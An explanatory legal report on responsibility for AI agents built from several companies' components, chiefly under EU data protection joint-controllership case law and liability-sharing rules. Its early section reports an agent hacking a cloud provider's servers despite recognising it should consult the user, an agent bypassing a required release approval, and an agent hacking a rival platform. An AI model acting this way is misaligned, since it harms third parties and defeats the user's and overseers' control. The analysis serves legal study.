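# Who answers for an AI agent assembled from many providers' components

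## What is an AI agent assembled from, and what does it mean to answer for it?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an agent books tickets, changes database records or sends payments itself, often with nobody approving the steps in between. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers and manage calendars, and individuals use them as personal assistants.

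Few agents come from a single company. One firm trains the model, others supply the tools, another combines them into a product, and a business or private person uses it. When the agent does harm, each of them had some influence over what happened, but none had full control. European data protection law addressed a similar problem before such agents existed through the concept of joint controllers, parties that together decide why and how to process personal data. Whether that concept suits agents better than product liability, negligence or contract depends first on what each supplier does.

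### One task, step by step

Suppose Alice asks an agent to book her a place in a popular class. Her request goes first to the orchestrator's software. The orchestrator is the company that assembles the agent by choosing its model, tools, instructions and permissions. Its software adds the orchestrator's standing instructions, a list of available tools and whatever it has stored from earlier sessions. The orchestrator can read and alter all of this. Alice controls her own words, including any limits she sets, and usually does not see the rest.

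The software then sends the whole bundle, as text, to the model. The model developer, the company that trained the model, typically keeps it on servers that the company owns or rents. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes a similar arrangement for AI services in general, in which the provider keeps control of the model while customers build it into applications of every kind, with few if any checks on who those customers are or what they intend. The developer can retrain the model or tighten its safety limits, and it can cut a customer off unless it has released the model for download.

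The model's reply is also text. It may propose a step and name a tool, for instance the browser, with an instruction to click at a certain point on the booking page. Nothing has happened in the outside world yet. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same loop and stresses that the coordinating software determines whether to act on the model's reply, however inappropriate it is. Burgess concludes that responsibility falls downstream, on whoever accepts what another party supplies, and finally on the user who chose to employ the whole chain. The observation about control is correct, but the conclusion goes too far. A company can refuse a bad instruction only if it can recognise one, and whoever wrote the coordinating software's filter did so before knowing what the model would propose.

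If the filter lets the step through, a tool provider carries it out. A tool provider is a company whose service the agent calls to act or fetch information, such as a browser, database or payment service. It receives a command to click, generally without Alice's request or the reasoning that led to the command. It can rewrite its tool, restrict who may use it and cap calls, but it can't control when an agent will call the tool or for what purpose. The booking page belongs to somebody who may have no dealings with any of these companies.

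The orchestrator's software receives the result, perhaps a new page or an error message, and passes it to the model. It includes an updated account of the situation because the model keeps no memory of the previous exchange. The model then proposes a next step, and the loop repeats until Alice has her place or something stops it. Each pass can bring in another tool and another company. Cobbe and colleagues observed that a chain of services may differ each time it runs, and that the full list of those involved may become clear only after the outcome.

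How much of this Alice can watch varies by product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Ten agents gave a detailed record of their actions, and six gave a summary of the model's reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. The index also shows that agents are normally assembled from several firms' parts. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers run their own models, while most of the other firms rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside tools.

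### Four kinds of company and a user

The deployer is the last of the four kinds of company, after the model developer, the tool provider and the orchestrator. It puts the agent to work for its own ends, as a bank does when it gives one to its clerks. The deployer decides what the agent is for, which internal data it may access and when a member of staff must approve an action. The user is the person who gives the agent a task.

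One firm may fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the software around it and can see the setting in which it runs, though Staufer and colleagues note that, like every other company, it has limited control over outside tools. In Breeze, an agent builder from the business software company HubSpot, OpenAI's models do the reasoning and HubSpot supplies the orchestration. HubSpot's business customers are the deployers, but they also take on part of the orchestrator's job by filling in templates that fix what each agent does. According to the index, the result is a joint product that neither HubSpot nor its customer fully controls, and neither can fully see what the other contributed.

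Users can also shape an agent's behaviour. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), names three groups that do so: the developers who design and tune the agent, the team that deploys and configures it, and the user, who sets the goals and may also choose which tools the agent can use.

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides the actors more finely. IMDA convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The paper's annex lists nine kinds of actor, with separate entries for the company that provides orchestration software and the company that runs it for clients.

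The names for these parties also vary between texts. The Singapore paper calls the orchestrator the "system provider". The EU AI Act, the Union's general statute on AI, imposes duties on parties that *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls model providers, system providers and deployers. The Act does not count people who use a system for private purposes as deployers. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find this vocabulary unhelpful because they want a name for the firms between the developer and the business using the system. They call those firms "deployers" and the Act's deployers "users". A text that holds "the deployer" responsible may therefore mean either the orchestrator or the orchestrator's customer.

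### Alice, company Y and cloud provider Z

Alice and her class come from the Singapore paper, where the booking goes badly wrong. Company Y offers a personal assistant that can operate a computer. Y's terms allow everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings and forbid illegal ones. They also state that the agent may sometimes take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for what it does. Alice gives the agent a secure link to a document, hosted by cloud provider Z, that contains her name, phone number and the details of a credit card with a payment limit. With every new task, she also tells the agent to ask her before making any purchase she has not authorised or taking any other sensitive or high-impact step.

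The class opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, as its service agreement permits, and the agent cannot open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get the data, although Z has taken industry-standard security measures. Z suffers further downtime and financial loss. The agent also makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers later lose money to identity theft. In its written reasoning before the break-in, the model classed it as a high-impact action on which Alice should be consulted, but decided to go ahead because she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

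The case is invented, but the working group heard of a similar real one. An agent had repaired a fault in a company's software and needed the head of engineering to approve the release. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent bypassed the approval. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform.

In the Singapore case, Y is the orchestrator, supplied by an unnamed model developer and an unnamed browser tool provider. Z is the injured party, which IMDA classes as a third party. But IMDA acknowledges that agents were actively using Z's systems, so on a broad reading Z was also a tool provider. No company is the deployer. The group briefly considered giving that role to Alice but preferred to keep her as the user.

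This variant, which is not in the Singapore paper, adds the missing company. An employer, D, obtains Y's agent for its staff and gives the agent access to their files at Z. Alice, who works for D, asks the agent to book her a training course that opens at midnight, and the rest happens as before. D now decides whether its staff have the agent, what data it may access and whether anyone must approve its actions. AEPD uses a similar office example, in which an agent detects a trip in an employee's calendar and buys the tickets. AEPD advises first asking how one would analyse the same job if an office assistant or a hired travel agency did it.

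### Three senses of answering

Answering for an agent can mean owing a duty to a regulator, having to pay the person harmed, or bearing the cost once all the parties have settled with one another. After a single incident, these burdens may fall on different companies.

A company can breach its duty to a regulator without harming anyone. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, places its main duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. As Reed and colleagues explain, Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for meeting the law's principles and requires it to demonstrate that it does. A regulator may fine a controller that fails, but the fine does not compensate the strangers whose documents became public.

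Those strangers and Z want money from someone who can pay. Such claims belong to private law, which is the subject of the Singapore paper. The paper does not cover data protection or other regulation.

A party that has paid the victim may have a right to recover from the others what they should have borne. This right, called recourse, determines who bears the cost in the end. Z might sue Y, Y might recover part of the sum from the model developer, and D might have promised in its contract to cover some of Y's losses. Contracts have most of their effect at this stage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a contract allocates loss between deployer and provider but not to the person harmed. Z never agreed to Y's terms of use, so the sentence in them that makes users responsible does not bind Z.

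Suppose Z has lost $100,000 in the employer variant, and a court sets Y's share at 50 per cent, the model developer's at 30 and D's at 20. Under several liability, each responsible party owes Z only its own share, so if Y is bankrupt, Z collects only $50,000. Under joint and several liability, Z may claim the whole loss from any one of them and will probably choose the richest. If that is the model developer, it pays $100,000 and can then claim $50,000 from Y and $20,000 from D. If Y is bankrupt, the developer bears $80,000 of the loss, unless local law divides Y's unpaid share among the solvent parties. When everyone can pay, the final shares are the same under both rules, but the rules differ in who has to pursue each party for its share and who bears the loss when one can't pay.

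Under strict liability, Z does not have to prove carelessness, though it would still have to show what caused its loss and, in a product liability claim, that the product was defective. A legislature can combine strict liability with either way of sharing. IMDA discusses one such combination, in which the model developer, the orchestrator and the deployer are all strictly liable, the victim claims against any of them, and they then divide the bill according to relative responsibility. The law could instead name one company that always pays first and recovers from the others later, to spare the victim a long wait.

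### Why assembly makes the question hard

Knowledge about an agent is scattered among the firms that supply it. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limitations and how they tend to fail, but not how anyone will use them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they fit it to the setting where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about weaknesses that others found further up the supply chain. Commercial secrecy prevents some of this knowledge from being shared, and sometimes a supplier is unaware of the risk it has created.

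Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen these gaps. One reason is that an agent adds stored memory, tools and outside systems to the model, and the model developer will not have tested how they interact. Staufer and colleagues found safety documentation specific to the agent, rather than the underlying model, for only four of the 30 products they studied. Companies may have run tests that they did not publish, but customers cannot rely on results they have not seen. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have so far documented little about how the companies in these chains relate to one another.

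Fuller disclosure would narrow the gaps in knowledge, but it would do less about harm that comes from combining parts that each work as designed. Cobbe and colleagues argued in 2023 that a statistical guarantee for one component may fail when that component is combined with others, and that suppliers may have evaluated their components against different threats, which makes the whole hard to evaluate. Reed and colleagues apply this argument to agents, where a risk may lie in the interaction of several firms' technologies and stay hidden until the agent is in use. AEPD warns for the same reason against simply adding up the weaknesses of the parts, because their interaction can create new ones.

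In Alice's case the browser tool executed each command correctly, and Z kept to its service agreement. It is debatable whether the model and Y's software also worked as designed. Alice had asked for a check before any high-impact step, and a model that overrides such an instruction has arguably failed at something its developer should have trained it to do. Y could perhaps have built the check into its software, so that it didn't depend on the model's reply. The Singapore group still thought it possible that every company had taken reasonable care and the break-in had happened anyway.

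*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that when one layer of an AI system fails, the participant that controls that layer should be liable. It adds that recording a downstream firm as the system's owner does not make the firm responsible for layers it does not control. This rule is sensible when a browser clicks the wrong button, but it cannot be applied to the break-in at Z until someone establishes which layer failed, and there may have been no such failure.

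## When does partial influence make a company a joint controller, and what does it then owe?

Under the GDPR, a company's responsibility depends on what it decided about other people's data, so a court can begin assessing responsibility before anyone knows which component failed. Article 4(7) defines the controller as whoever "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. The purposes are why the data are processed, and the means are how. Personal data are any information about an identifiable human being, and processing is almost anything done with it, including storing, publishing and deleting it. A company that processes personal data on a controller's behalf is a processor and has narrower duties.

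Article 26 applies when two or more controllers jointly determine the purposes and means of processing. They must agree openly on who will perform which of the law's duties, and make the essence of that agreement available to the people whose data they process. Those people may exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers, whatever the agreement provides.

Neither article specifies how much influence amounts to determining something, or when two companies' decisions become joint. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has worked this out in a series of cases since 2018. It answers national courts' questions about EU law and leaves them to decide the disputes, often after checking the facts. The first three judgments, from 2018 and 2019, interpret Directive 95/46, which the GDPR replaced. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose members include the national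 data protection authorities, considers them still valid because the elements of the definition have not changed.

### Six judgments

Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German education company, ran a fan page on Facebook and received anonymous visitor statistics, which Facebook produced from data it collected with cookies. The regional data protection authority ordered the company to deactivate the page because, according to the barristers' chambers 5RB, neither the company nor Facebook had told visitors that Facebook collected and used their data this way. The company objected that it was not responsible for what Facebook did.

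In June 2018 the CJEU held that a company with a fan page on Facebook was jointly responsible with Facebook for the processing of visitors' data. The company had set parameters for the page, based on its target audience and on what it wanted to promote, and so had helped determine how Facebook processed the data. The two were jointly responsible even though Facebook wanted to improve its advertising, the company wanted to manage its publicity, and the company never saw any personal data. The Court's press release, *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), adds that the data protection authority could act against both the company and Facebook's German subsidiary. Joint responsibility is not necessarily equal, however, because the parties may take part at different stages and to different degrees, and later judgments repeat this qualification.

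A month later the Court applied this reasoning to a case that did not involve a platform. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes about the people they visited when preaching from door to door, and the Finnish authorities had prohibited the religious community from collecting this data unless it complied with data protection law. The Court held that the community was a controller jointly with its members, although nobody had established that it saw the notes or gave written instructions about them. The community had organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching, which served its aim of spreading the faith, and it knew in general terms that members were collecting data.

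Morgan Lewis' *European Court of Justice sheds light* (2018), a law firm's note on the case, quotes the Court's formula that anyone who influences the processing for their own purposes, and so helps determine its purposes and means, may be a controller. The Court has used the same formula in later judgments on the subject.

Read broadly, joint control could make a company answerable for whatever its partners later do with the data. The CJEU limited that responsibility in July 2019, in a case about Fashion ID, an online clothes shop with Facebook's Like button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked on it or had a Facebook account (Open Legal Blog Archive, *CJEU ruling on websites using Facebook Like buttons*, 2019). A German consumer association sued to stop this.

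The Court divided the processing into stages. Fashion ID was a joint controller with Facebook for collecting the data and sending them to Facebook. Neither would have happened if the shop had not installed the button, which it did to make its goods more visible on the social network. According to the CJEU's press release, Facebook received data for its own commercial use in return. According to 5RB's summary of the ruling, the shop was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it had no control over those operations. Its duties to inform visitors and, where necessary, obtain their consent therefore covered only the collection and transmission.

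The limit applies only within data protection law. The Court stated it "without prejudice to any civil liability provided for in national law", so a company that is not a controller of a later stage may still owe damages for that stage under national law, for example for negligence.

The parties in all three cases had chosen to work together, but in the next case they disagreed even about that. In March 2020 Lithuania's health minister instructed the National Public Health Centre to acquire an IT system for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19. Someone claiming to represent the centre emailed a company, ITSS, to say the centre had selected it to build a mobile app, and the centre's employees wrote to ITSS about the questions the app would ask. From early April to late May 2020, 3,802 people used the app and entered details such as their names, addresses and personal identification numbers.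 The centre never signed a contract for the app and in June ended the purchase for lack of money. Lithuania's data protection inspectorate fined the centre €12,000 and ITSS €3,000, treating them as joint controllers. The centre maintained that ITSS was the sole controller, while ITSS maintained that it was only the centre's processor.

In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras prie Sveikatos apsaugos ministerijos* (2023), the CJEU ruled that an organisation in the position of the public health centre in that case may be a controller even if it has processed no data itself and never acquired the app. The centre had commissioned the app for its own objective, expected it to process users' data, and taken an active part in deciding which questions it would ask them. The app's privacy policy named the centre as a controller, but this would count only if the centre had consented to it.

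The Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had proposed a slightly narrower rule. Inside Privacy's *CJEU's Advocate General issues opinion on concept of controller* reports that, under this proposal, the centre would have been a controller if it had expressly or implicitly agreed to the app's release. Under the Court's rule, the centre avoids being a controller only if it expressly objected before the release, so an organisation that knows a release is coming and says nothing risks being a controller.

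Under the judgment, companies can also be joint controllers without a formal agreement. Article 26 requires joint controllers to make an arrangement, but they are joint controllers even if they fail to make one. They may decide together or separately, provided that separate decisions complement each other and each has a tangible impact on the purposes and means of processing. The judgment does not mention AI, but Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, reads it as the Grand Chamber's first ruling on responsibility for the use of personal data by AI tools.

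IAB Europe, an association of digital advertising businesses, was further from the data than any of these parties. It had written rules for recording whether internet users consent to advertising uses of their data. Consent banner software stores each user's choice as a string of characters, which websites share with data brokers and advertising platforms. The Belgian data protection authority held that IAB Europe was a controller and fined it €250,000. According to Orrick's *CJEU Issues Landmark Adtech Decision on Personal Data and Joint Control* (2024), the association objected that it had no access to the data its members processed and did not combine the string with the IP addresses that would identify users.

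The CJEU's *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024) rejected the objection about access. A standards body is a joint controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and so determines the purposes and means together with its members. IAB Europe's framework set binding technical rules and specified in detail how members had to store and pass on the consent data. LexBlog's *EU Court of Justice confirms earlier case law on broad interpretation* (2024) mentions a further sign of influence, the association's power to suspend members. But the Court repeated the limit from the Like button case. IAB Europe would be responsible for later processing by others, such as the use of people's preferences to target advertisements at them, only if someone proved that it had influenced that stage too.

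In the most recent of the six cases, the other controller was unknown. On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace owned by the company Russmedia. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia took it down within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A first court awarded her €7,000, but a second reversed the award, holding that Russmedia merely hosted what its users published. The Court of Appeal in Cluj then referred questions to the CJEU.

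The CJEU accepted that the advertiser had principally determined the purposes and means. But Russmedia was also a controller, since the advertisement reached the public only through its marketplace. The Court found that Russmedia had purposes of its own, relying partly on terms of use that let the company copy users' advertisements, change them and pass them to partners without giving a reason. Russmedia shared the advertiser's aim of making the advertisement public, though not the harmful aim behind it. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Data protection* (2025), the operator of such a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before it publishes them. It must check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent, and otherwise refuse publication unless another exception applies. It must also take security measures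 against unlawful copying, and it cannot rely on EU law's liability exemptions for hosts.

EU Law Analysis (2025) reports that some commentators doubt how far the ruling applies to other situations. How far it applies depends on which part of the Court's reasoning one emphasises. Perhaps few hosts claim such wide rights over what their users post, and those that claim none could try to argue that the ruling does not cover them. But the Court also found that an operator exerts influence by deciding how long advertisements appear and under which headings, and nearly every marketplace does that.

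### The test in steps

In its Guidelines 07/2020, the EDPB drew a general test from the first three judgments. One of its examples illustrates the test. Company Y wants to hire staff and uses a recruitment service that company X created. X searches for suitable people both in its own database and among the CVs that applicants sent to Y.

1. Pick out the processing. A company may be a joint controller of one operation and have nothing to do with the next. In the example, the operation is the search for candidates across both sets of CVs. It is also necessary to look at the operations together, because steps that seem separate may form a set with one joint purpose.

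2. Find each party's purpose. The parties need not want the same thing, but their purposes must at least be closely linked or complementary. Y wants to fill its posts, and X wants better matches because they increase its revenue. A supplier that has no purpose of its own in the processing and simply earns a fee is a processor.

3. Find each party's influence on the means. The essential means are which data the parties process, whose data these are, how long they keep them and who has access. Only controllers may decide these matters. Non-essential means, such as the type of software or the details of security, can be left to a processor. Joint controllers need not all settle every essential point. X designed the service, while Y decided to add its applicants' CVs to the pool, which affected whose data X would search.

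4. Ask how the decisions fit together. X and Y never formally took a decision together, but their separate decisions converge. They complement each other and are necessary for this search to take place. An important criterion is whether the processing would be impossible without both parties' participation in the purposes and means, so that what one does is "inextricably linked" to what the other does.

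5. Start again for the next operation. X alone is the controller for managing its database, and Y alone for the interviews and contracts that follow.

The parties' own description of their roles carries limited weight. A company that decides why and how to process the data is a controller, even if the contract calls it a processor. Where there is no reason to doubt the contract, a regulator may follow it.

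In the fourth step, a provider does not become a joint controller just because its service is indispensable. A cloud storage provider remains a processor as long as it stores a shop's customer list only on the shop's behalf and instructions, even if the shop could not keep the list without it. This holds even if the provider wrote the contract alone and won't negotiate it, because the shop counts as having determined the means when it chose the service for its purposes. A standard tool leads to joint controllership when its supplier also pursues an aim of its own in the processing, as Facebook did with the Like button.

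The CJEU's 2023 wording is also a little looser than the Board's. The Court required converging decisions to complement each other and have a tangible impact, but did not add the Board's condition that the processing be impossible without both parties. A company that argues the processing could have happened without it may therefore do better under the guidelines than in court.

### What falls outside

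Companies often exchange personal data without becoming joint controllers. When a travel agency sends a customer's details to an airline and a hotel chain to book a package, the EDPB regards all three as separate controllers, because each uses the data for its own activities and by its own means. If they set up a shared booking platform and agree on which data to store and who may see them, they become joint controllers for the platform and for any joint marketing they do with each other's customer lists, but each remains solely responsible for its other uses of personal data.

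Sharing infrastructure does not by itself make companies joint controllers. The companies in a corporate group may keep their customer lists in one database on the parent company's servers. If each decides for itself who sees its records and when to delete them, and none uses the others' data, each is a separate controller and the parent is a processor for the storage. Data can also pass along a chain of organisations that each have their own purpose and means. The Board calls these successive independent controllers. An example is an employer that sends salary data to the tax authority because the law requires it.

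Payroll shows the difference between a processor and a separate controller. An employer tells an administration firm whom to pay, how much and by what date, and how long to store the data. The firm is a processor, even though it chooses its own software. The bank that makes the payments decides independently which data it needs and how long to keep them, so it is a controller of its own processing, though not jointly with the employer. A technician who fixes a software bug and might see some records by accident is neither a controller nor a processor.

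A processor can also become a controller by exceeding its instructions. Under Article 28(10), for example, a marketing firm that uses a client's customer list to develop its own business becomes the controller for that use. The client is not a joint controller of that use merely because it handed over the list.

This leaves some doubt about whether ITSS, the Lithuanian app company, was a processor or a controller. The Lithuanian court noted that ITSS seemed to have no aim other than being paid, which under the Board's test would make it a processor. However, the centre had apparently never authorised the app's release in the app stores. If the centre could not reasonably be taken to have consented to that release, ITSS would be a controller for the processing that followed. The CJEU explained the rules for both situations and left the national court to classify ITSS.

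### Dividing the work

Article 26 of the GDPR requires joint controllers to agree on who does what, in particular who informs people about the processing and who answers their requests, for example to see or delete their data. The EDPB advises them to include their other duties, such as security, reporting data breaches and assessing risks before the processing begins. The GDPR does not prescribe a form for the arrangement, but the EDPB recommends a binding contract so that each party can hold the other liable for breaking it.

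Joint controllers need not divide their duties evenly, but they should take account of who is able to perform each one. If only one of the companies deals with the public, it is usually better placed to inform people. Some duties are hard to divide, however. Companies that share a data processing tool must each use the data only for permitted purposes and take appropriate measures to keep it secure.

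A small business may find it hard to obtain any arrangement from a large platform. The Board acknowledges that one party's greater influence can complicate the agreement, but the imbalance does not release either party from its duties. The Lithuanian ruling leads to the same result, since companies can be joint controllers without an arrangement and then breach Article 26 by not having one.

The arrangement binds the companies that made it. It may name a contact point, but a person who wants to see or delete their data can go to any of the joint controllers, and that company can't refuse on the grounds that the arrangement gives the task to another. In the 2020 consultation version of its guidelines, the EDPB stated that regulators aren't bound by the companies' view of whether they are joint controllers, or by their choice of contact point.

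### Unequal fines and full compensation

A regulator assesses each joint controller separately. It can issue a reprimand, order changes or ban the processing, and it can also impose a fine. The CJEU held in the Lithuanian case that a regulator can fine a controller only if it establishes that the controller infringed the GDPR intentionally or negligently. It is enough that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct infringed the law, even if it did not know which provision it was breaking. Its managers need not have known of the conduct. A regulator can also fine a controller for what its processor did on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way the controller could not reasonably be taken to have consented to.

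Under Article 83, the amount of a fine depends on factors including the gravity of the infringement, the harm to the people affected, earlier infringements and each party's degree of responsibility in light of the safeguards it had put in place. The maximum is €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for failures such as having no Article 26 arrangement, and €20 million or 4 per cent for breaches of the basic principles or of people's rights, whichever is higher in each case. Two joint controllers of the same processing can therefore receive very different fines, as the Lithuanian centre and ITSS did.

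Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who has suffered damage because of an infringement of the regulation can claim compensation. The damage may be financial or, as in the Romanian woman's case, non-material. Article 82(2) makes any controller involved in the infringing processing liable. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Article 82(3) exempts a company that proves it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage, and the victim does not have to prove that the company was responsible.

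If several companies remain liable after this, Article 82(4) makes each of them liable for the entire damage. This joint and several liability applies to all controllers and processors that took part in the same processing and are responsible for the damage, even if they are not joint controllers. Joint controllership still matters because it can make a company a controller of processing that somebody else carried out, and so expose it to the claim. Under Article 82(5), a company that has paid in full can then recover the others' shares from them.

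The travel companies illustrate this, with invented figures. The agency, the hotel chain and the airline run their shared booking platform as joint controllers, and their arrangement makes the agency responsible for security. The agency fails to install an update, a hotel chain employee notices the weakness but does not report it, and the airline never checks anything. Criminals copy a customer's identity document and card details from the platform, costing her €30,000. A court finds that the companies infringed the GDPR and assigns 60 per cent of the responsibility to the agency, 30 per cent to the hotel chain and 10 per cent to the airline.

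The customer sues only the airline, perhaps because it has an office in her city. The airline must pay her the full €30,000, even though its own share is only €3,000. The arrangement that made the agency responsible for security is no defence against her. Afterwards the airline can recover €18,000 from the agency and €9,000 from the hotel chain. The table gives the final cost to each company in this case and in three variants.

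| What happens | Agency | Hotel chain | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | €18,000 | €9,000 | €3,000 |
| The agency is bankrupt and pays nothing | €0 | €9,000 | €21,000 |
| The airline proves that it was not in any way responsible | €20,000 | €10,000 | €0 |
| The data leak from the hotel chain's own guest records | €0 | €30,000 | €0 |

In the second row, the airline bears the agency's part because Article 82(5) lets it claim from the hotel chain only the hotel chain's own part. National rules on shared debts might spread the shortfall differently. In the third row, the customer would have to sue one of the other two companies, and the calculation assumes the court keeps their parts in the same two-to-one proportion. In the last row, the stage-by-stage limit applies. The guest records lie outside the shared platform, so the agency and the airline are not controllers of that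 processing, and the hotel chain bears the loss alone.

As the first and third rows show, the airline owes the customer the full amount if it bears 10 per cent of the responsibility, but nothing if it bears none. A company with slight influence therefore has a strong reason to dispute whether it was responsible at all. The exact percentage matters only later, in claims between the companies.

If all three companies are defendants in the same proceedings, the court can also divide the compensation among them according to their responsibility, where national law provides for this and as long as the customer still receives full and effective compensation. This option is set out in Recital 146 of the GDPR, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble.

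The regulator might also fine the agency €200,000 and the hotel chain €50,000, and only reprimand the airline. Neither the agency nor the hotel chain can use Article 82(5) to pass on its fine, because that provision covers only compensation.

Fines and compensation differ in this way because they serve different purposes. A fine must be proportionate and deter the party that pays it, so it depends on that party's conduct. Compensation must cover one person's loss, which is the same size however many companies contributed to it. Article 82(4) holds each of those companies liable for the whole loss to ensure that the person is effectively compensated. Once the person has been paid, the companies divide the cost among themselves according to their share of responsibility.

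The Russmedia case illustrates the risk to a claimant if each party owed only its own part of the damage. The CJEU did not rule on how to share the damages, and the Romanian courts still had to decide the claim. But if Russmedia is liable under Article 82, it owes the woman compensation for her entire damage, even though the advertiser had the larger part in causing it. Otherwise, she would have to collect the rest from the advertiser, whom nobody has identified. Russmedia has a right of recourse against the advertiser, but that right may be of little use.

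## Which suppliers of an AI agent would be joint controllers?

Data protection law covers only one of the two kinds of harm in Alice's case. The documents the agent made public identify people, so exposing them is processing of personal data, and those people can rely on the GDPR. Z's downtime is not processing of personal data, so Z must rely on negligence, contract or some other law to claim for its lost business, even though the same break-in caused both harms. A customer whose exposed file contained only machine drawings is in the same position as Z.

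Which suppliers would be joint controllers for the exposed files depends on who decided why and how to process the data at each stage. None of the six CJEU judgments concerned an AI agent, and the data protection authorities that have written about AI suppliers have taken different positions.

### What the regulators have said

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, treats an AI agent as a means of processing that a controller may choose, like any other software. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* interprets the guidance to mean that an agent's technical autonomy does not change who is a controller, joint controller or processor.

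AEPD classifies outside services by what data they receive and why, and its classification does not include joint controllers. A service that supplies opening hours and cannot link the query to a user has no role under the GDPR. One that receives personal data for the task, such as a hosted language model, is a processor. If the agent fetches an employee's billing details from a car rental firm that the employer has hired, the firm is a separate controller. If another company supplies the whole agent, AEPD treats it as a processor, like a travel agency working for an employer. In the EDPB's example a travel agency is a controller, but there it serves the traveller directly.

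The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) applies the same definitions under the UK GDPR but leans the other way. In its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, published in 2024, it thought joint control likely for closed models, which customers use without access to their inner workings. The developer chooses the model's training data, architecture and safeguards, and these choices partly determine how the model will handle data in use. A customer that can neither understand nor change those choices lacks control over the processing, even though its contract may name it sole controller. The ICO accepted that a developer could be a processor, for instance if it gives the customer enough information to check that the processing is lawful.

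The consultation drew 16 responses. Developers accepted that they were controllers for training, but the technology sector mostly argued that developers were only processors once a customer started using the model. The ICO kept its position but softened the wording slightly, saying that joint control is more likely where both parties keep shared objectives or influence during deployment.

One of the replies came from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank funded by member companies. Its *Allocating Controllership across the Generative AI Supply Chain* (2024) argues that joint control should not be the starting assumption, because the deployer chooses the use, judges whether the model suits it and decides whether to feed in personal data, while the developer often does not know what the deployer is doing. CIPL would usually treat the two as separate controllers in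 sequence, the developer for training and the deployer for use. In its view, how much the developer discloses matters for transparency but does not determine who is a controller, and a deployer cannot shift its obligations to the developer by skipping its own checks.

Both arguments have gaps. CIPL equates "jointly determine" with "agree", but the CJEU held in the Lithuanian case that separate decisions are enough if they complement each other. A developer's distance from the data is also not a complete defence after the IAB Europe judgment. The ICO concentrates on influence over the means, but the CJEU also considers whether a company exerted its influence for its own purposes. When a law firm uses a model to summarise legal documents, the developer has shaped the tool but usually has no purpose of its own in processing those documents beyond earning its fee. For ordinary use, CIPL's result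 therefore seems closer to EU law than the ICO's, as long as the developer does not keep the data for its own use.

The authorities have said less about agents specifically. The ICO's January 2026 report on agentic AI, *Tech futures*, lists the difficulty of determining controller and processor roles along the supply chain as one of the new risks. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO does not intend the report as guidance.

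The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) promised joint guidelines with the European Commission in 2026 on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. In mid-2026 *A view from Brussels*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, expected a draft soon and perhaps a final version by the end of the year. A Microsoft strategist quoted in IAPP's *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says* wanted regulators to stop assuming a single provider and a single deployer, because her company often combines several models into systems that interact with other systems.

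### Training the model

The model developer is the controller for training, since it decides to build the model and selects the data. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, treats a chatbot provider that trains its model on publicly available web data as the controller, and the ICO agrees. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, say that the roles of the companies that gather such data should be assessed case by case. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* explains that a firm that scrapes the web on the developer's documented instructions is probably a processor. If the firm built its dataset independently, it and the developer are each responsible for their own processing, unless they determined the purposes and means together.

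The employer, D, has no part in this unless it supplies data for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on narrower material. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, examined fine-tuning in a three-month pilot with Eggsplain, a company that supplies applications built on other firms' models. IMY's *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026) concludes that a supplier that tunes a model on its own initiative, to offer it to many customers, is normally the controller. If the supplier tunes the model for one customer, and that customer sets the purpose, provides the data and decides what to test against, the supplier is normally a processor, even if it picks the tools and some technical settings.

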